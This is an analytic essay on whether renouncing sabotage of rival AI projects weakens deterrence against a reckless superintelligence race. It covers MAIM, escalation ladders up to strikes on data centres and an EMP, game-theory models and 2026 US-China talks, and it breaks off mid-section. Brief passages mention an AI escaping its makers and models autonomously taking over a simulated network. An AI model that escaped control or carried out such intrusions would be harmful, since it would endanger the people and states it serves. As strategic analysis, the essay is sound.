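# Whether renouncing sabotage of rival AI projects removes a check on reckless racing

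## The threat, the pledge and the question

Governments increasingly treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power. The United States and China lead the field. Some strategists think that whichever of them first builds superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the country could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. A state that sees a rival nearing superintelligence has a motive to sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds.

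Strategists disagree about how the threat of sabotage affects the AI race. Some think it keeps states from risking everything to win. Others think it makes states hide their work, hurry and expect an attack, so they want states to promise not to sabotage each other's AI projects.

### Sabotage, dashes and restraint

In this debate, sabotage means deliberately disrupting a rival state's AI project. It can go undetected. Developers make an AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialized chips work for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. An intruder in the developer's network could corrupt the data or code so that the run fails or produces a somewhat worse model. The engineers might spend weeks looking for a bug and never learn that anyone had attacked them.

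A more visible kind of sabotage targets the data center's power or cooling. The chips use a great deal of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so losing either one can stop the work, even if the attacker never touches the model. The owner would notice at once but may not know who did it. The most violent option is to destroy the data center with missiles or bombs. That would probably kill people, and most victims would treat it as an act of war.

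Spying alone is not sabotage, and neither is refusing to sell a rival what it needs. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese entities can rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such restrictions may slow China down, but a promise not to sabotage would leave them in place. Spying and sabotage can be hard to tell apart in a computer network. An intruder with enough access to copy a model may also have enough to damage it, and a victim who discovers the intrusion has to guess at its purpose.

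"Reckless racing" here means a dash, an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence first that accepts higher risks of accident and conflict. A state making a dash might cut short the safety tests on one system to start on the next. It might also hand all its AI research to AI systems that build their own successors, a process called intelligence recursion.

Restrained development is continued AI development without a dash. A restrained state may still build enormous data centers and compete hard for customers and military uses. From outside, much of this could look like the early stages of a dash. A false alarm occurs when a rival mistakes restrained development for a dash. Visibility is how reliably and how early a state can tell which of the two its rival is doing.

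Two more terms describe the attacker's motive. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when a state bombs a data center because it fears what the models trained there will make possible in two years. A state attacks preemptively when it believes its rival is about to attack. For example, it might disable foreign hackers' servers after learning that they are about to shut down its power plants, and it would do this even if the rival had no AI project.

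Sabotage to stop a dash is preventive. But a state that expects such sabotage at any moment may come to see a preemptive attack as self-defense, so a conflict that starts with a preventive motive can easily acquire a preemptive one.

### The threat and the promise to give it up

The best-known account of the threat is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in which states would sabotage a rival's bid for sole AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the three expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, and therefore to stop that rival by force, through cyberattacks on its data centers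 or strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure.

A non-sabotage pledge is a state's public promise not to sabotage rival states' AI projects, an idea that the political scientist Michael Mazarr has put forward. A state can make the promise unilaterally, without anyone else's consent. If Washington did so, Beijing would keep every option it has now, and Washington would have given up a way of stopping China in return for whatever reassurance the promise brought. States can also make the promise mutually, so that each gives up the same thing and can consider itself released if the other breaks the promise. They would have to negotiate a mutual pledge and agree on what counts as sabotage, which is awkward because sabotage overlaps with spying.

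Either form of the pledge leaves the hackers and missiles in place, so if it works, it works by changing what other states expect.

The question is then a comparison. Take a state that is deciding whether to dash. Is it more likely to do so while its rivals threaten sabotage, or after they have renounced it? Write *p*(threat) for the probability of a dash with the threat in place and *p*(pledge) for the probability once rivals have renounced it. The threat is a check on reckless racing if

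*p*(threat) < *p*(pledge),

and the gap between the two numbers measures how much of a check it is. If the inequality runs the other way, the threat has been feeding the race that its advocates hope to restrain.

A dash that happens under the threat does not refute the case for deterrence, because there might have been more dashes without the threat. Restraint under the threat does not prove the case either, since the state may have held back for other reasons, such as fear of losing control of its own systems. The comparison is with a world where the threat has been renounced but sabotage is still possible. If nobody believes the pledge, the probability of a dash will be similar with or without it, whether or not threats deter.

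The comparison also leaves open whether a pledge would be wise. A pledge could make a dash somewhat more likely and still prevent a war that would have started with a missile strike on a data center. Someone who feared the war more than the dash could reasonably favor the pledge while conceding that it removes a check.

### Two fears

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two fears that a state in this position may have. One is the fear of being attacked, since a rival may sabotage its AI project, perhaps soon. The other is the fear of being overtaken, since a rival with much better AI could be dangerous even if it never interfered with the state's own project.

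Fear of attack gives a state reason to guard its data centers, scatter them and conceal what goes on inside, while fear of being overtaken gives it reason to spend more and skip precautions. These effects can overlap, since a state that expects an attack next year may rush to finish this year. A pledge not to sabotage rivals eases their fear of attack if they believe it. It does nothing directly about anyone's fear of being overtaken, and it may well increase that fear in the state that makes it, because that state has promised not to use one of its means of stopping a rival that pulls ahead.

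Official American talk in 2026 often reflects a fear of being overtaken. AsiaOne reports that after a summit with China in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American AI labs had to keep their technological lead as the best defense against Chinese models, which he called "dangerous" and linked to cyberattacks. A promise not to sabotage rival projects would not address the fear of losing that lead.

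Fear of attack can create a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe, and both end up worse off. For example, a government might draw up plans to disable a rival's data centers purely as insurance, but if the rival learned of them, it would see only a threat.

### Where governments stand

Something like this happened on a small scale in the late summer of 2026, over a report from a Washington think tank rather than a government. In August the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. The report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs at human level across a wide range of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Stokes assumes for the sake of analysis that AGI is imminent or already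 here, and does not predict when it will arrive. He works through the choices facing Washington and Beijing, from the phase when both are pursuing AGI to the phase when both have it.

Stokes recommends that Washington run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against China's pursuit of AGI, but he does not say what it should decide. He also calls for diplomatic channels with China on AI, and for a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. His advice includes preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which suggests he is not confident that intervention would succeed.

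Two of his judgments weigh against using force quickly. He thinks AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state with AGI would still need to turn it into wealth and power, and sometimes could not. If he is right, being overtaken is less catastrophic than MAIM's advocates assume, at least at the level of AGI. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. An American government that assumed otherwise would run some risk of a false alarm.

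The press coverage was much more warlike. The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presents bombing as Stokes's own advice. Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes more of the argument. There Stokes discusses what a "laggard state" could do about a leader, including sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." He also says that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." Stokes did therefore raise the subject himself, but the headlines omit his warning that strikes are the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. The French site Developpez.com quotes that warning in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*.

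Within about a week, a US think tank's proposal to hold an exercise had reached Chinese readers as a threat to attack them. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), on the Chinese portal China.com (中华网), is headlined, in translation, "Reckless in the extreme: US think tank actually proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centers." The portal does not speak for Beijing, nor does the think tank set American policy.

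The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, as CNAS notes, told their representatives to arrange further talks. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua published the Chinese announcement as *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

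The American version calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue." Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence in the sense used here.

Bessent described the purpose in November, shortly before the leaders met again, saying the two countries would go on competing but needed to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists shared testing methods and direct alerts about serious incidents among the plans. At the September summit, the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI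 safety channel* (2026).

An incident channel could matter a good deal for sabotage. If a large Chinese data center failed without explanation, Beijing could ask Washington about it before deciding that it was under attack. But Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, so the channel might not serve this purpose. A government can also answer promptly and truthfully without promising anything about what it will do next.

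The November meeting in Shenzhen added a statement about military AI. According to Bessent, as reported by AsiaOne, Trump and Xi agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, remarks that neither side has explained how this will work. Even if it works perfectly, the agreement doesn't restrict what a military can target. A missile strike on a data center would comply as long as a person ordered it, and a covert cyberattack might not count as a major operation.

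No state appears to have pledged, alone or with others, not to sabotage rival AI projects, and the reported results of the September and November summits include no such pledge. The AI agreements announced there do not threaten sabotage either. For now the threat rests mostly on what states can do and what strategists write about sabotage, so a government that made the pledge might be renouncing something it had never said it would do.

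## The case that sabotage threats restrain a dash

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), partly as a forecast of how great powers will behave and partly as advice on making that behavior less dangerous. Their case that the threat of sabotage prevents a dash breaks down into six premises:

1. States cannot tolerate a rival having superintelligence alone.
2. Rivals can see a dash in time to act.
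3. They can disrupt it.
4. The state considering a dash believes that they would.
5. It would rather hold back than have its project disrupted.
6. If it holds back, its rivals leave its project alone.

A state for which all six are true has good reason not to dash. If any one is false, the conclusion no longer follows. If rivals could live with one country having superintelligence, they would be unlikely to risk a war to prevent it. If they can't see the dash, or can't disrupt it, it goes ahead. It also goes ahead if the dasher thinks they are bluffing, and if they are not, they then attack. A state that fears being overtaken more than it fears sabotage will dash even if it expects to be sabotaged. And a state whose rivals will sabotage it whether or not it dashes gains nothing by holding back.

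Most of the premises can be partly true. A government that thinks its rivals have an even chance of wrecking its project may be less keen to dash than one that thinks they have no chance. So the threat can be a partial check if every premise holds to some extent, but it is no check if any one of them is plainly false.

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has estimated probabilities for a shorter version of the argument, in which the United States leads and China threatens it. Delaney thinks it about 70% likely that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage sets American AI back by at least six months. If that also happens, he gives a 60% chance that the US backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all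 three happen.

These are one researcher's guesses. He treats them as largely independent, though he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the US to hit back hard. The 25% also measures something slightly different from deterrence, because he assumes real attacks, whereas a threat that deters perfectly never has to be carried out.

### Disabling a project instead of punishing a state

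Nuclear deterrence works by threatening punishment through a retaliatory second strike. Under MAIM, the threat is to disable a rival's AI project before it produces superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They call it preemption, though in the terms used here it is prevention.

The threat has to work beforehand because it may be useless afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the contrast with a short calculation. Suppose a nuclear first strike wipes out the enemy's arsenal with probability π and wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise it fails, and retaliation costs the attacker *D*. Either way the attacker pays an upfront cost *I*. It breaks even when

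π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0,

which means that the prize has to be worth at least

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, an attacker with even odds of success needs a prize worth 102, and one with a one-in-ten chance needs a prize worth 910. As π approaches zero, the necessary prize grows without limit, which is why a reliable second strike makes attacking unattractive. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, nobody has a second strike. The winner dominates the loser in every domain, and if the winner fails to control its AI, the loser suffers the disaster too. Under those assumptions, anything that deters a dash has to happen before the dash succeeds.

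This difference answers some objections to MAIM. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence stable and doubt that MAIM clearly has any of them. Two of these are that the victim knows who attacked it and that its means of retaliation survive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on neither. A government has reason to fear a ruined training run even if it would never learn who ruined it.

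But that reply doesn't address a third item on the list, the near certainty that retaliation will succeed. Sabotage meant to disable a project has to be far more thorough than a strike meant to punish a country. A second strike that destroys half its targets is still a catastrophe for the country it hits, while sabotage that disables half of an AI project may only delay it.

MAIM's supporters don't always distinguish the two. For example, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, urges Washington to make clear that a rival's destabilizing AI project "will provoke retaliation." That sounds like punishment, which MAIM may need, as the objections below suggest.

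### How bad it would be to come second

Hendrycks and Khoja fear a country whose AI scientists and engineers outperform every human. It could design new weapons faster than others could respond to them, perhaps including some that overcome nuclear deterrence. Its rivals also couldn't rely on its promises. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that Russia would take no comfort from American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

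Several critics doubt that one country would get so far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney point out that capabilities may keep advancing steadily, without a sudden jump, and in 2025 they put China only about six months behind the US. A rival could also steal the leading model, and its nuclear forces might survive whatever the leader invented. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a country dominates others through AI only if it stays in control of the AI, which gets harder the faster the AI improves.

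Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become enormous during an intelligence recursion. If AI systems did years of research in that time, a country that started six months behind might never catch up. A defender of MAIM made the same point in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article, and added that stealing a model arguably maims the rival's project, since it narrows the gap. A non-sabotage pledge would still allow such theft, since it is only spying.

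The point about control doesn't make a dash any more tolerable, because an AI that escaped its makers would also endanger their rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that even a country's allies would be alarmed if that country started a recursion.

Deterrence, though, depends more on what governments believe than on who is right. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and do not think a moment of strategic defeat is approaching. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence at all.

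Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Chinese analysts are surely as alert to the stakes as American ones, and that spies and military hackers need little reason to study a rival's data centers and prepare attacks on them. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right about the preparations, but a leader would have to be much more frightened to order an attack. The first premise looks most plausible for a dash that relies on recursion, and much less plausible for a rival that is simply ahead.

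### What sabotage can reach

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to use an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps that gives the other side a chance to back down after each one. The ladder starts with covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers or power plants, and finally wider hostilities against targets unconnected with AI.

Delaney describes how China might escalate its sabotage. At a fairly low level, it might hire American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or damage grid connections. A more serious step would be to assassinate leading AI researchers. The most extreme would be to detonate a nuclear weapon high above the United States, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would wreck electronics across much of the country and could set AI development back by years.

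Hendrycks and Khoja think current projects are easy targets. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in data centers too large and hot to bury easily out of reach of missiles. Security at most AI companies is lax, and AI is making it easier to break in. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help, though nobody was defending it.

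David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that even if saboteurs got into a rival's systems, they would delay the project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference, and they can go back to the last good version. An attack on the chips would have to spread across machines of different makes, run by different organizations, and operators could cut the power before it got far. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the US and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going.

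Missiles have a similar coverage problem. Mazarr thinks that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even a devastating attack on data centers would leave the underlying science intact. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that better algorithms and chips keep reducing the hardware needed for a given capability, so a dash may eventually not require big data centers. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI progress for a while but is unlikely to halt it permanently.

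However, delay alone might be enough to restrain a dash, because a state dashes to finish first. A six-month delay hardly matters to a state that is five years ahead, but it erases a six-month lead. Delaney adds that China might plant hidden flaws in an American model, or just announce that it had. The US might then be unable to trust the model with military work, which it would need the model to do if it wanted to dominate other states.

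To restrain a dash, sabotage would have to delay only one side. If each side sabotages the other about equally, as in Abecassis's war games, both may be delayed while the leader keeps its lead.

Defenses could improve too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a state-backed project to have much better security than today's companies. Large numbers of AI systems would find and fix software flaws, and better surveillance would help catch saboteurs. If that made cyberattacks and covert sabotage nearly impossible, a rival could stop the project only with missiles.

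Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this dangerously unstable. A state might wrongly conclude that a rival is training its most advanced AI in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. To keep its threat credible, the state would have to consider firing missiles at the building and risking nuclear war. It couldn't send a milder warning first, because the lower steps of the escalation ladder would no longer work. They don't reject deterrence on these grounds, because a race also raises the risk of nuclear war and they can't tell which raises it more.

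MAIM's supporters would rather avoid that situation by leaving AI projects vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. For anyone who prefers MAIM to an American dash, Delaney suggests building data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity.

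This is a lot to ask of a government, or of a company with trade secrets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and a data center that Chinese hackers can enter may be open to others too. Other strategists recommend the opposite. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden its parts. If governments take that advice, the third premise will weaken over time, whether or not anyone renounces sabotage.

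### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A state that is able to attack a rival's AI project may not dare to, because the victim can threaten to hit back. Wildeford and Delaney think this is the biggest problem for MAIM. They note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If Chinese leaders believed that threat, they might choose to risk American superintelligence rather than nuclear war, and American leaders who knew this could dash without much fear of sabotage.

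Washington could make such warnings more explicit. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the US commit to specific responses if another state steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure. A largely classified policy would contain the details, and the public would get a vaguer version. The responses it mentions, such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences, are mild. They might deter routine meddling, but they probably wouldn't deter a state that thought its survival was at stake.

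Rivals may also struggle to decide when to strike. AI improves gradually, so a state can approach superintelligence in steps that each look too small to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold at which a government would decide to start a war, which is one reason he says the threat "just isn't credible."

Hendrycks and Khoja offer intelligence recursion as the threshold, but they deny that a threat has to be precise. American generals have indicated that the US might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Similarly, Delaney points out that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably send more jets if it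 knew that nobody would shoot.

Hendrycks and Khoja's example, though, is the same American policy that Wildeford and Delaney cite against them. If a vague nuclear threat protects the American power grid from Chinese hackers, it may well protect American data centers too.

Almost everyone now regards training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data center as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments grasp the danger. They argue that a bid for total dominance is itself the aggressive act, which makes sabotaging it self-defense, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but unless norms change before the dash begins, whoever makes it will still think the threat is a bluff.

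A government could show that it was serious by escalating slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it can use early, limited attacks to signal to a rival that the rival has crossed a line. That works only if the rival knows it is under attack and has some idea why. If its engineers blame a bug for a failed training run, they haven't been warned. Covert sabotage can slow a project without anyone admitting to it, but it can't serve as a warning unless the rival can tell who is responsible.

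A more general weakness of the ladder is that MAIM needs a step severe enough to ruin a dash but mild enough that a government would really take it. Cyberattacks are already common between rival states, so a threat of more is credible, but they may do little lasting damage. Missile strikes might do far more, but a threat to launch them is much harder to believe. The range of usable steps between these depends on how well projects are defended, which is one reason the dispute over hardening data centers matters so much.

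### The price of holding back

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, writing for the American research organization RAND, object that even a credible threat might not deter. They argue that a state that halts its AI development loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as describing the result in both cases as "loss of the program." If so, a government might as well attempt a dash, even if it thinks there is a 90% chance that sabotage will stop it. A 10% chance of winning is still better than giving up the program for certain, provided the sabotage does no other harm.

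The objection is sound if holding back means halting development, but much weaker if the state can continue restrained development. Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie the more severe threats to especially risky methods such as intelligence recursion. A state that avoided those methods could keep its data centers, commercial AI and most of its military uses of AI. A dash would put all of these at risk, so if it had a 90% chance of failure, many governments would hold back.

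MIRI's Abecassis thinks the stakes are too high for the threat of sabotage alone to outweigh them. If a government believes that the winner will rule the world and the loser will be at its mercy, the prospect of a delay will do little to deter it. Its rivals would have to threaten punishment that reaches beyond the AI project, which carries a greater danger of war. Mazarr adds that a state that finished before its rivals attacked could then prevent the attack, so the threat may give states a reason to hurry.

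Abecassis concedes that governments are often averse to risk. A leader may refuse a gamble that looks good on average if it will probably end in the loss of a huge investment or in a wider conflict. Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, which should make an American president readier to back down. A president who feared looking weak could say that the US was slowing down because of its own worries about safety.

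Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state facing the response they describe would dash no matter what. But they argue the threat would be useful even against one that did. That state would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which would slow it down. It might choose safer methods than recursion if those were less likely to provoke an attack. And if it hardened its data centers and refused all talks, other states would at least know it was determined to dash.

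Only the second of these benefits makes a dash less likely. When the threat of sabotage leads a state to give up recursion, the state moves some way back toward restrained development. Slowing a dash gives others time to respond but does not prevent it, and a state that shows its intentions by hardening its data centers has not held back at all.

Hendrycks and Khoja also claim that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. Few governments would open their data centers to a rival's inspectors without a strong reason, and fear of sabotage might be one. Abecassis, in MIRI's analysis, finds this reasoning circular. To threaten an attack whenever a rival crosses some line, a state must be able to detect the crossing, which it may not be able to do without inspections. It could avoid this problem by threatening something else the rival values, but Abecassis regards that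 as a kind of blackmail that states would have reason to resist.

The problem is less circular if spying already reveals a good deal. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine deterrence starting with each country's own spies and hackers and later developing into formal verification. Their proposal depends on whether the spies would see enough at the start.

### Safety for a state that holds back

The last premise gets less attention than the others, perhaps because it sounds modest. The threat of sabotage can deter a state from dashing only if the state can avoid sabotage by not dashing. If its rivals will attack anyway, it may as well dash.

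Rivals could have reasons to attack anyway. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which sabotage, or the threat of it, keeps everyone's AI capabilities low, and notes that if sabotage were easy enough, states could use it to stop rivals from getting highly capable AI. Restrained development also produces highly capable AI eventually, so it could be a target too. Easier sabotage therefore makes the third premise more likely to hold but also gives states more temptation to violate the sixth.

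A state may also alarm its rivals without meaning to. As Abecassis points out, a model that is better at programming in general is probably better at AI research too. A company that only wanted to sell a programming assistant could bring its country closer to recursion, and a rival might see no difference between that and a deliberate dash.

MAIM's supporters want governments to solve this by talking. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that governments discuss what they would find threatening and keep revising the lines as AI changes. They would begin with small interventions, which leave room to correct a mistake. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own in exchange for American restraint. China would have a practical reason to accept them, because the US would very likely escalate if China raced ahead while holding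 American projects back.

That bargain suits two countries with strong AI programs but offers less to a country with a weaker one. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Such a country could fall hopelessly behind even if the leaders never dashed, so their restraint might not satisfy it.

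### What a pledge would remove

If the argument for MAIM is right, a pledge not to sabotage rival projects removes a check on a dash only where all six premises hold, at least in part. Withdrawing the threat of sabotage won't change a government's behavior if it thinks its rivals are bluffing, if its project is already too well protected, or if it is so afraid of coming second that it would dash despite any amount of sabotage.

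To satisfy the sixth premise, a state could promise to leave restrained projects alone while still threatening to sabotage a dash. This would strengthen deterrence because the rival would have more to gain by holding back. A full non-sabotage pledge gives the same reassurance but removes the threat.

The threat of sabotage is strongest against a state that needs intelligence recursion to win, runs it in a few large and poorly defended data centers, has a great deal to lose, and faces a rival that would plausibly attack. This is also where the pledge, if believed, would do the most to weaken restraint on a dash.

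## How the threat of sabotage can speed up a race

A government that expects sabotage will try to protect its AI project, perhaps by finishing sooner, hiding the work or preparing to strike first. Any of these can bring it closer to a dash or frighten its rivals into one. If these effects outweigh the deterrence described above, *p*(threat) is higher than *p*(pledge), and renouncing sabotage would slow the race.

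The argument draws on older work about how states that would all prefer peace can still end up racing or fighting.

### Safety that frightens others

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except criminals. States can rarely protect themselves without alarming other states. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that size could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies, so it threatened Germany whatever Britain intended.

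Jervis thinks the dilemma depends most on how badly a state would be hurt if it trusted a rival who then took advantage. A state can wait and see if it could survive such a mistake, but otherwise it has to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. He gives the example of the American debate over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, catastrophe would be "all but certain." Strategists now have a similar disagreement about how bad it would be to come second in developing superintelligence.

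The dilemma also gets worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. In 1914, Europe's armies believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilization, so each side felt pressure to strike first. The navies felt no such pressure and prepared to defend themselves at the start of the war, because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made it hopeless to attack a fleet in port. On land, trenches and machine guns turned out to give defenders an enormous advantage, but the armies' mistaken belief had already added to the pressure for war.

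Offense and defense are very hard to tell apart in AI because the same chips can run a customer-service product this year and an intelligence recursion the next. It is less clear whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, since people disagree about what sabotage can reach, but governments will act on their beliefs about which side has it.

### When fear feeds on itself

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asks whether fear of attack can lead two sides into a fight that neither wants. He imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

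In his simplest model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, and suffering one costs *h*. If both attack at once, each gets 0. Let *P* be the probability that the other side attacks for no good reason, perhaps through madness or a mistake. A state that attacks can expect (1 − *P*)*h*, while a state that waits can expect (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. Waiting is better as long as

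*P* < 1 − *h*.

If *h* is 0.5, each side can tolerate almost a 50% chance that the other will attack irrationally. Below that limit, each side can see that the other has no reason to attack out of fear, so the fear doesn't grow. Above it, both attack at once.

Calm and well-informed governments could therefore tolerate a good deal of suspicion. But if *h* is 0.9, the limit falls to 10%, and a government that expected a successful strike to make it the only one with superintelligence might put *h* that high or higher. Schelling suggests that a state in this position should visibly reduce its own ability to attack by surprise. If each side's surprise attack works only half the time, the limit rises from 10% to 55%. A non-sabotage pledge doesn't raise the limit, because it leaves the ability to attack intact. It can only persuade the rival that *P* is small.

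Schelling also found two ways in which fear does build up. The first is nervousness. A frightened man is more likely to shoot, which frightens the other man, and so on. The second comes from warning systems and needs no emotion. A system that catches more real attacks will also mistake more seagulls for bombers. If each side makes its system quicker to react as it becomes more worried, each becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other more reason to worry.

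AI projects could easily end up with something similar. A government might authorize software to disable foreign servers as soon as it detects an intrusion at a major AI company, because waiting for a human analyst could mean losing the training run. Its rival would probably do the same, and an ordinary spying operation could then set off both systems.

### Why full information may not be enough

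In Schelling's account, states fight because each worries about what the other will do. But a state may also attack a rival it understands perfectly. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states fight even though war leaves them with less to share. They have private information about their own strength and resolve, which they are tempted to misrepresent, and they can't always commit to keeping a deal. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) develops the second reason.

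Take two states bargaining over something valuable, one of which is getting stronger. War would destroy a fraction *d* of the prize, so there is always a peaceful division that both would prefer. The rising state could offer its rival a generous share for years to come. But once it is strong enough, it will stop paying, and the rival knows this. If the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase by Δ, and both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now when

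Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war destroys 20% of the prize, the declining state will fight to prevent a shift of more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough to make it fight. An advantage in striking first can lead to war in much the same way, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to attack first, which shifts power toward the rival.

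The model helps explain why sabotage is more tempting than war. A nuclear war would destroy most of what the two sides were competing for, whereas a covert cyberattack might destroy very little. The numbers in Powell's model don't apply directly to sabotage, because war in the model settles the dispute permanently and sabotage usually only delays a rival. But the less destructive an attack seems and the faster the balance of power is shifting, the harder it is for the leading country to reassure the one falling behind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two reasons to superintelligence and concludes that the inability to make binding deals is the more dangerous one.

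Even a leader in an AI race that means no harm is therefore right to worry about attack. The leader's response to that worry determines whether the threat speeds up the race.

### Finishing before the attack

The simplest way for a project to protect itself from sabotage is to finish early. An American project might, for example, need six months to train a system and plan to spend another six testing it before letting it do AI research. If the government thinks there is a 5% chance each month that Chinese sabotage will cripple the work, the project has a 54% chance of escaping over the twelve months. Skipping the tests would raise that to 74%, so the threat gives the developers a good reason to drop their safety work.

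However, the calculation assumes that the monthly risk is the same whatever the project does, while MAIM's supporters want it to depend on the project's behavior. If skipping the tests raised the risk to 10% a month, the shorter project would have a 53% chance of escaping attack, and the developers would gain nothing by hurrying. So the threat speeds up a state that expects to be attacked eventually, whatever it does, but restrains one that believes it can avoid an attack by going slowly.

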